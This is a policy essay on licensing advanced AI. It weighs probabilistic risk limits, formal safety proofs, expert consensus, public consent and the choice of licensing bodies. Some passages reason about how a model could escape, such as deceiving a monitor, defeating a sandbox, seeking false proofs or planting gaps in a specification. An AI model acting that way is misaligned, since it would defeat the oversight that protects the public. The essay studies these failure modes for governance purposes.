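Some licensors ask for a numerical estimate of risk as well as an argument for safety. Under American aviation rules, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An applicant for an AI license would submit a list of the ways its system could cause a catastrophe, with a probability for each and the data behind it. The licensor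 would check whether the list was complete and the data supported the figures. It would refuse the license if the total probability exceeded the limit, or if an important figure was a guess.

Engineers can't measure such small risks directly by testing, so they calculate them from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an AI model has a one-in-100 chance of attempting to escape in a given year, its monitor has a one-in-100 chance of missing the attempt, and its sandbox has a one-in-100 chance of failing to stop it. If these failures are independent, the risk of an escape that year is one in a million.

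The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A model skilled enough to deceive the monitor is probably also good at finding holes in the sandbox. If there were even one chance in 1,000 that the model would attempt to escape and could defeat both, the risk of escape would be at least one in 1,000, even if multiplying the separate failure rates gave a much smaller figure. Aircraft engineers also worry about shared causes, such as a fire that cuts two hydraulic lines, but a model, unlike a fire, could deliberately search for a way past the second safeguard.

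Calculated risks can differ greatly from experience, even for machines as well understood as nuclear reactors. By March 2011, commercial reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered core meltdowns. That is a rate of one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American goal. Most of those five reactors were never subject to that goal, so this doesn't show that American calculations were wrong. But even this rough check took decades of operation and several disasters, and nobody could check an estimate of the risk of losing control to a superintelligence that way.

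The law would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all licensed models together. If society accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the licensor approved 20 models a year, each model could carry at most a one-in-200,000 chance.

For a general agent, any figure near one in a million would today rest mostly on judgment. Requiring applicants to write down their figures can still help the licensor see which one matters most and ask for better evidence. But requiring them to meet such a strict bound would either block every capable agent or reward the applicant with the most optimistic experts.

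### Formal proof

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a computer can check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe control of AGI. They distinguish a world that happens to turn out safe from one where people can be extremely confident beforehand that it will be safe.

Under their proposal, engineers would define limits on an AI's actions and require a proof that each action it recommends stays within them. No one would need to understand how the AI thinks, because its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a short, simple program can check it. This would let people oversee a system much more intelligent than themselves, where testing fails. A deceptive system could search for a false proof that the checker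 would accept, but if the checker is correct, no such proof exists.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides such a guarantee into three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** sets out which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

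For an insulin pump, the world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification requires that blood sugar never fall below a dangerous level. The verifier checks a proof that no dose the pump can choose would break this requirement for any patient the model allows. The applicant submits all three parts. A computer can check the proof in minutes, and then the licensor has to judge whether the world model and the specification are right.

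No proof can settle that. The model might leave out an illness that makes patients unusually sensitive to insulin. The specification forbids low blood sugar but says nothing about high blood sugar, so a pump that never gave any insulin would satisfy it and could kill the patient. The true risk therefore has three sources:

risk of harm ≤ risk the proof allows + chance that the world model is wrong + chance that the specification misses the harm

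If the proof limits the first risk to one in a billion, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, the applicant can't claim a total risk below about 1%.

Both parts are far harder to write for a general AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Roman Yampolskiy, collects several objections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove an AGI would stay near its original goal, unless it were an imaginary design that needed infeasible computation. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. Another objection is that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments.

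The point about physics is weak, since bridges built on Newton's laws did not fall down when Einstein revised them.

Unpredictable environments are a more serious problem, and Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial reply. They argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. It can also account for uncertainty. If engineers don't know how a patient will react to insulin, the model can include every plausible reaction, and the proof then has to cover the worst of them. Engineers can also use several world models.

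Checking an AI's actions against a world model and a safety specification works when the system can affect only a few things. For an agent that talks to people and writes software, a cautious model would have to treat almost any consequence as possible, so the verifier would reject almost every action. A specification such as "do not harm people" would also need a mathematical definition of harm, which nobody has.

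Even successful proofs about ordinary software depend on assumptions that can turn out to be false. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification, after roughly 20 person-years of work. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read protected memory. The proof was still valid, but it assumed hardware without that flaw, so the developers had to add a defense for the affected chips.

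AI can now do much of the proving. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and newer systems have gone on to research mathematics. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that automated theorem proving would make verification more routine. But mathematicians give these systems an exact statement to prove, and AI safety lacks such a statement. An AI could also draft the world model and specification, but people would have to check thousands of lines for gaps, including any the AI had left on purpose.

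Proofs that are easy to produce still have limited use for a licensor. For example, a developer could prove that its sandbox software blocks every network connection except those on a list, and use that proof as evidence in a safety case.

### Which standards a system could meet today

The table gives a rough judgment of what four kinds of system could show about loss of control. It leaves out misuse by people.

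| System | Tests | Safety case | Risk below one in a million | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Yes | Yes, from its design | Plausible, from its design | Only for limits on its output |
| Small coding agent | Yes, if clearly too weak to escape | Yes | Not from tests alone | Only for its sandbox |
| Leading coding agent | Perhaps, but a pass proves little | Perhaps for contained training, hardly for open use | No | Only for parts of its sandbox |
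| Superintelligent planner | No valid test | No | No | No |

Tests and safety cases are therefore usable licensing standards today, because developers of modest systems can meet them and a licensor can use them to tell a good application from a bad one. Developers can barely produce a serious safety case for the most capable agents, and such a case would probably justify training in a closed environment before it justified release.

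Requiring a strict numerical bound or a full formal proof of safety amounts to banning any capable general agent. A drafter may want that for superintelligence, and the requirement has the advantage of stating what would end the ban. But a license that nobody can get still lets officials decide later to accept a weaker proof. A legislature that wants a prohibition should enact one, and keep for itself the decision to replace it with a proof requirement once someone has shown that such a proof is possible.

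## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions for approval

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". This would leave scientists and the public to decide whether an applicant's evidence is good enough.

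Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. More than 700 people had signed by then, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*. By July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives a conflicting total of 134,015, which was the same in February and June 2026 and so doesn't seem to be a running count. Neither total measures scientific agreement, since anyone can sign.

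### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, who favors voluntary certification of AI developers, objected that the statement is too vague to turn into policy. It gives no number for "broad" or "strong", and the institute defines superintelligence in two ways. The statement's website defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, requires only "most" tasks.

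The institute says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, a goal that doesn't require legal precision. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as one version of the ban the signatories want. They would keep it in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, but they leave the main gap unfilled because they don't say how anyone would establish that.

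A more serious objection is that nobody could ever meet the condition. Scientists would have to agree on the safety of a machine that doesn't exist, and the ban would stop anyone from building one to test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, replies in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. His reply depends on such measures being possible. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, says in Hardin's account that people could by definition neither understand nor control a superintelligence. If he is right, the ban would be permanent, so the signatories apparently disagree about whether it could ever end.

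Scientists can sometimes agree in advance that a new machine is safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, physicists at CERN concluded that its collisions could not destroy the Earth. Their main argument was that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the stars with similar or greater energy for billions of years. Superintelligence has no such natural precedent, and AI researchers have no theory as well tested as particle physics. Scientific consensus that a superintelligence is safe is possible in principle, but it could take decades to reach.

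Others doubted the statement would have any effect. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that the institute had asked in its 2023 letter for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 anyway. The American and British bills have since taken up the idea of a ban, so the statement has had more influence than the 2023 letter.

### The claim that experts must accept

The 2025 statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute supports alongside trade unions and Christian groups, sets a weaker condition. According to the text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, experts need only agree that it "can be done" safely. A researcher who knew of a sound method but expected companies not to follow it fully could accept that superintelligence can be done safely and still reject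 the claim that it will be.

A legislature deciding whether to open a licensing process at all could require scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. A licensor has a particular developer and plan to judge, so it should require consensus that this developer will build it safely under that plan. Otherwise, agreement that one laboratory's method works could let through competitors that don't use it.

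"Safely" also needs a numerical threshold. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through either misalignment or misuse. Hardly any useful technology meets that standard. A licensor could instead ask experts to accept or reject a specific claim, such as that the chance of people permanently losing control of the system is below one in 100,000 if the developer trains and runs it as planned.

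Experts should also be able to answer that they can't judge, and the licensor should count this as not accepting the claim. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts say they can't judge, and 38 of the other 40 accept the claim. Then 95% of those with an opinion accept it, but only 38% of all the experts do.

### Who counts as an expert

Hardin's list of signatories includes Nobel laureates in physics and economics. Their names help a campaign, but a Nobel Prize in either field is little evidence that the winner can judge a plan for controlling AI. A licensor would need experts in machine learning, AI safety, computer security and the safety of other dangerous technologies.

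The mix of experts who vote affects the result. People often choose to study AI catastrophe because they worry about it, while people who build commercial models may have chosen that work because they don't. Even AI experts may not know the arguments about AI risk. Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Cohen's case against long-term planning agents depends on similar reasoning. A licensor could require experts to read the best arguments from both sides before they vote.

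Financial interest is harder to deal with, because the people who know the most advanced systems best usually work for the companies that build them. They aren't all optimists. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI quotes Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the developers of superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". But the applicant's shareholders could make a fortune from approval, so they and the applicant's staff should give evidence without voting. Employees of competitors shouldn't vote either, since they might want to block a rival or set a lenient precedent for themselves. Researchers should disclose any grants from groups that campaign for a ban.

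Disclosure rules work only if someone enforces them. The US National Academies published a study of genetically engineered crops in 2016. *Conflicts of Interest among Committee Members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) found that six of the study's 20 committee members had financial conflicts that the study did not disclose.

### Existing ways to measure agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) measures agreement without a vote. Its authors, nominated by governments and other organizations, review the published research and answer comments from outside reviewers. They grade their confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and how consistent it is. They can also state a probability, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which gives it political weight but lets them press for softer wording.

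This method preserves the reasons behind a conclusion, which a licensor needs. But a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and much of the evidence about leading AI models is unpublished. The nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, comes out more often, but it describes disagreements among experts and doesn't certify any system as safe. Its chair, Bengio, signed the 2025 statement, and AI companies would probably object if he were still allowed to certify a consensus.

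A national academy panel is smaller and usually faster. The US National Academies appoint a committee, often of 10 to 20 people, who study the evidence together and try to agree on a report. Members can question each other and commission new analysis. But they also feel pressure to agree, and may settle a dispute with wording that each side can interpret its own way. Whoever appoints the committee has a lot of influence, because a single dissenter on a 15-person panel lowers agreement to 93%.

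A survey reaches far more people, but most of them spend only a few minutes on it, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose 15% of the invited researchers respond and 95% of them accept that a system is safe. If only 80% of the others would accept it, agreement among all the invited researchers is about 82%.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that society can treat a claim as an established fact if at least 95% of the relevant scientists do, provided they form a large, international and diverse community. In June 2023, Vickers and colleagues tested a quick way to measure such agreement. They asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 answered.

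A 95% consensus threshold seems reasonable as a minimum for lifting a ban on superintelligence, but it gives less assurance here than it does for COVID-19. Scientists could study the virus directly, whereas a licensor would be asking them for a prediction about a new kind of system. The diversity condition also matters a lot because a few companies pay many of the field's leading researchers.

A licensor could combine these methods. A panel would first publish a detailed assessment, and a much larger group of experts would then vote on its conclusion.

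### What AI researchers say about control

AI researchers are far from 95% agreement that people could control superintelligence. The largest survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), collected responses in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues cite its finding that 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

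The wording of the questions affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A licensor should therefore choose the exact wording before it knows which version favors approval.

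Field's respondents fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many researchers who worry about these risks still don't want to stop the research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 70% opposed a halt on research aimed at AGI that would last until there was a way to fully control such systems. The question was about AGI and full control, not the superintelligence statement, but the result suggests that support for a similar condition may be weaker among researchers than among the public.

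These surveys predate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which may have changed some minds. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio joined a call by 400 scientists in October 2026 for strong regulation of advanced AI. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has long argued that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in.

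### When nine experts in ten agree

Suppose 90% of experts put the risk of catastrophe from a system at 0.1%, and the other 10% put it at 50%. The licensor can combine these estimates in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Share who put the risk below 1% | 90% |
| Median estimate | 0.1% |
| Average estimate | 5.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.2% |

If 90% of experts put the risk at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 50%, the average estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.09%. A licensor that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should expect this level of risk. A majority test would therefore approve a system about 50 times as dangerous as the majority believes.

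A 95% threshold would block this system, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If only 4% of experts put the risk at 50%, the system would still pass, with an average estimate of 2.1%. The average would fall to 0.2% only if no more than about one expert in 500 put the risk that high.

Even if the majority is right, the risk may be too high for approval. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it means 8 million expected deaths.

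There are good arguments against relying on the average. A few people can manipulate it. If the 10% of experts who put the risk at 50% answered 100% instead, the average would double to about 10%, while the median would not move. The average also ignores why experts disagree. If all the pessimists rely on one argument, whether it is sound matters more than how many people believe it. A licensor that gave the argument a 1% chance of being right would put the total risk at about 0.6%, and one that gave it a 30% chance would put the total at about 15%.

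The geometric mean of the odds gives more influence to very low estimates. If one expert put the risk at exactly zero, the combined risk would be zero, whatever the others answered. That makes it a bad choice for a licensor worried about rare catastrophes.

Real disagreements can resemble this example. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics debated for eight weeks. The groups remained far apart at the end, with a median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

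The licensor should treat the average as a warning that a minority sees a very large risk. It should then publish the minority's arguments and ask the applicant for evidence that answers them. A small group shouldn't be able to block approval forever by repeating an argument that experiments have refuted. But the licensor should require stronger evidence to overrule a warning of extinction than to overrule a complaint about an ordinary defect.

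### How often to ask

Systems and evidence change, so a licensor has to repeat the vote when a developer makes a major change. But repeated votes give a developer more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a system passes if at least 95% of a random sample of 200 experts accept that it is safe, and the licensor draws a new sample each year. If 93% of all experts accept that the system is safe, it has about a 17% chance of passing each vote and a 60% chance of passing at least one of five.

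Requiring two passes in a row would reduce the chance for any given pair of votes to about 3%. A law could use a clause like this one, invented for illustration:

The licensor may approve a system only if at least 95% of 200 qualified experts accept the stated limit on risk in two votes a year apart. The experts are selected at random, and none may have a financial interest in an AI developer.

The clause would make consensus necessary for approval but not sufficient. The 2025 statement works the same way, because it specifies only when the ban must stay in place.

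### What would count as public consent

Experts can estimate the risk of a superintelligence, but they have no special authority to decide whether its benefits are worth that risk. People might also reject a perfectly controllable system because it would take their jobs or give too much power to its owner. "Strong public buy-in" is therefore a separate condition from scientific consensus, and whether a proposal meets it depends on how a government measures it.

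In the institute's national poll, according to Hardin, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. But a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a fuller description, in which the 64% also includes people who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* puts that group at 30% of the public. If both figures come from the same question, only about 34% would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. Public support for lifting a ban could therefore be much harder to win than the support the poll shows for imposing one.

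The wording of a poll question can also influence the answers. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a survey in which Americans preferred human control to faster development by eight to one. A question about delaying medical cures might produce a different majority. A law that relied on polls would have to specify the wording and require a pollster with no stake in the result.

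A legislative vote measures whether elected representatives support a particular law. Representatives can study the details and attach conditions, but they answer to parties and donors as well as to voters, and few are elected for their views on AI. In most countries the legislature could also repeal the consensus condition by an ordinary vote, whereas a constitutional amendment or a treaty would be harder to undo.

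A referendum lets voters decide directly, but many may vote for reasons unrelated to the question. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would first have to create one. A drafter who wants "strong" consent could require a two-thirds majority and a minimum turnout, so that a result as narrow as Austria's would not decide the matter.

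A citizens' assembly measures what ordinary people think after they have studied a question. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent several weekends hearing evidence about abortion, and 64% of those voting in 2017 recommended allowing it without restriction as to reason. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly suits a technical subject like AI, but its organizers choose the witnesses and can influence the result. With 99 members, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, even if the selection is random.

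The Irish sequence would suit a superintelligence license. An assembly could examine the experts' conclusions in public, and a referendum or a legislative supermajority could then decide. The vote would have to take place before training starts, because voters might be unable to withdraw their consent once a superintelligence existed.

A vote in one country cannot establish the consent of everyone at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. China, which would have to join any effective treaty, has no competitive national elections or referendums. An international agreement would probably have to accept the consent of governments, which in some countries is weak evidence of what the public wants.

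## Who should grant the licenses

An official body still has to grant or refuse each license, even if experts advise it and voters consent. American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give powers over AI models to three existing departments, an intelligence agency and a new department. Other proposals rely on private auditors or an international body.

A licensor has to understand the technology, see the applicant's secrets and decide before the evidence goes out of date. It also has to be accountable to the public without giving in to politicians or the companies it reviews. These demands can conflict, because politicians who control a licensor closely enough to be accountable for its decisions can also order it to approve a model.

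### A new department or an existing one

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level department. According to Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the secretary, who could ignore their advice. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, so a president who wanted a particular model approved could replace a secretary who refused.

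The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is harder to control because its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. But the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, whose plan builds on the Sanders bill, proposes an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

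A new department would also start without experts. It might recruit some from AI companies, since the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters. But most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, far less than leading AI companies pay.

The Energy Department already has suitable staff. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and have kept secrets for decades. S. 2938, Senator Josh Hawley's bill, would give the department 90 days to set up a testing program. Under the text in AGORA, developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

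But a developer doesn't have to pass the tests. The program gives the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could release the model the next day even if those risks were alarming. The restriction also covers only release outside the company, so the company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

Hawley's bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days, the secretary must recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and the testing program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Testing first makes sense as a way to learn what a licensor can measure. But without a working licensor from the start, a ban would have to forbid everything above its threshold until one was ready.

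### Power to block a model

Two other proposals would let the government stop a model it considers dangerous. One is a Senate bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

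The House proposal is more detailed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after splitting their Great American AI Act into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary first issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, though the secretary can renew it on a fresh finding.

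If the developer objects, the secretary has to justify the order, whereas a license puts that burden on the developer. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, each with its own finding. The emergency order would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. That would leave less room for improvised measures like the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

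The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise this threshold by regulation, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. Better algorithms already loosen the rule by allowing equally capable models to be trained with fewer operations, and officials could only loosen it further.

Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would have developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA is good at protecting secrets and finding software flaws, but it would have a conflict of interest as a licensor, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also useful to a spy agency. The public would also be unlikely to learn why the agency had approved a model.

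### Private auditors with a government license

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors instead of models for routine supervision. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI companies. A developer must hire one if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier may inspect unredacted records at any time. It judges whether, given the company's safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

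To get a license, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It loses the license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw, which would make their reports less useful.

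Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. That is plausible, but verifiers also compete for customers, and a developer choosing between two licensed verifiers has a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A drafter could do the same for AI by having the government assign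 each verifier and pay it from a levy on developers.

Even an honest verifier under the FRONTIER Act can't refuse a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides what to do. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

State measures stop short of licensing. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Under annual audits, a developer audited in January could release a new model in March and not have it examined until the next January. Under a licensing system, the developer would need approval before the March release.

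The 2025 text of California's SB 813 let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered. Certification gave developers a defense against some lawsuits, but they could operate without it. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required auditors to enroll with a state agency before doing certain audits, but left developers free to release their models.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of its targets. A single national system would spare companies contradictory demands. But if the federal verifiers were lenient, a state could no longer require another audit.

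### An international licensor

A national licensing body can't stop another country from approving something dangerous. In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China make up the first Executive Council, which can act only unanimously. The council appoints the head of the technical body, sets its budget and approves inspections at short notice. The technical body does the daily work, but according to MIRI's summary, either country can veto its decisions.

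The United States and China would have to share a lot of information with each other. To reduce the risk of theft, the technical body's staff might examine a developer's data in person at the training site. Companies in each country would still worry about the other country's inspectors learning their methods. The agreement's low compute limits make this risk easier to accept, because nobody could legally use those methods to train a more advanced general model.

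The earlier treaty draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its Article III creates an agency with a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none of which has a veto. The other ten serve two-year terms. Countries fund the agency on a scale based on the UN's, so it doesn't depend on fees from applicants.

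The council tries to reach consensus on important matters for 24 hours, then votes. The quorum is ten and a simple majority decides, so six countries could raise a compute threshold against the wishes of both the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country joining under those rules.

Small countries' votes may also be for sale. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the council. A country with no AI industry might see little reason to refuse aid offered by a government that wanted a model approved.

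Another model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed something like an IAEA for the most capable AI, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The real IAEA doesn't go that far. National regulators license reactors, while the agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency modeled closely on the IAEA would track chips and training runs and leave licensing to each country.

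*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests a third arrangement, in which an international body certifies countries instead of models. It would check whether a country's own regulator enforced minimum standards, and other countries could refuse AI products from countries that failed. Such a body would need less staff and access to fewer secrets than a global licensor. But it would find out that a national regulator had become too lenient only after some models had already been approved.

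### What a second veto does to mistakes

Voting rules affect how often a licensor makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous system with probability *a* and wrongly refuses a harmless one with probability *r*. If two independent reviewers must both approve,

false approval rate = a²

false refusal rate = 1 − (1 − r)²

With the error rates from the earlier invented example, 10% and 5%, the results are:

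| Who must approve | Dangerous systems approved | Harmless systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Giving a second reviewer a veto cuts false approvals to a tenth and nearly doubles false refusals. In the earlier example, where the licensor reviewed 93 harmless systems and 7 dangerous ones, adding a second full review for $200 million would block about 4.4 more harmless systems a year and prevent 0.63 dangerous releases. That is worth the money if a dangerous release costs more than about $390 million, as a catastrophe easily would. A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, but lets through nearly three times as many dangerous systems as two reviewers who can each veto.

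The benefit of requiring two governments to approve each license depends on their making different mistakes. Two governments that read the same report from the same technical body will tend to miss the same dangers. If each would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous systems on its own, both would approve 1% of them if their mistakes were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their mistakes were 0.5. Each country should therefore run some tests of its own and keep them secret from the other until both have finished.

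Governments also use vetoes to get other things they want. Suppose each government blocks one application in five, whatever its merits, to get a concession on tariffs or Taiwan. Together they would refuse 42% of harmless systems, or about 39 of the 93. The second veto would now pay for itself only if a dangerous release cost more than about $830 million.

They could also trade approvals. If Washington agreed to approve a Chinese company's flagship model in return for Beijing approving an American one, neither government would use its veto to stop a dangerous system covered by the deal.

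In the early Cold War, the great powers blocked each other's preferred candidates for UN membership. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that a country may not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others, but the deadlock continued until 1955, when the UN admitted 16 countries in a package deal. A treaty on AI could require a written technical reason for every refused license, but the UN's experience suggests that governments would find such a reason whenever they wanted to refuse one.

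Unanimity is also dangerous when it applies to enforcement, because a veto that keeps a doubtful system off when used on a license can protect a country that may be cheating when used on an inspection. MIRI's draft has its council approve short-notice inspections, so if unanimity applies there too, China and the United States could each block inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting such an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. A licensing treaty could similarly require both countries to approve a system but let either one suspend it.

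### The case that licensing protects large companies

An old objection to licensing is that the licensed industry ends up benefiting from it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. An established company pays close attention to its regulator because it has a lot to gain from influencing it, while each member of the public loses only a little and mostly doesn't notice. Companies that might have entered the industry don't have lobbyists yet.

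The cost of applying can keep small companies out. NuScale, a company designing small nuclear reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application to have a design certified. If applying for an AI license cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to that of a $50 million run. A large company can also sell its existing models while it waits for a decision, whereas a start-up may run out of money.

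The licensor also depends on applicants for knowledge, because they built the models, know which tests are informative, and employ most of the people who can interpret the results. Reviewers who work with the same few companies for years may come to share their view of what is normal, and some will hope for a job there. So a licensor could become lenient with the companies it knows and strict with everyone else. Those companies might even support a demanding standard if it matched what they already did.

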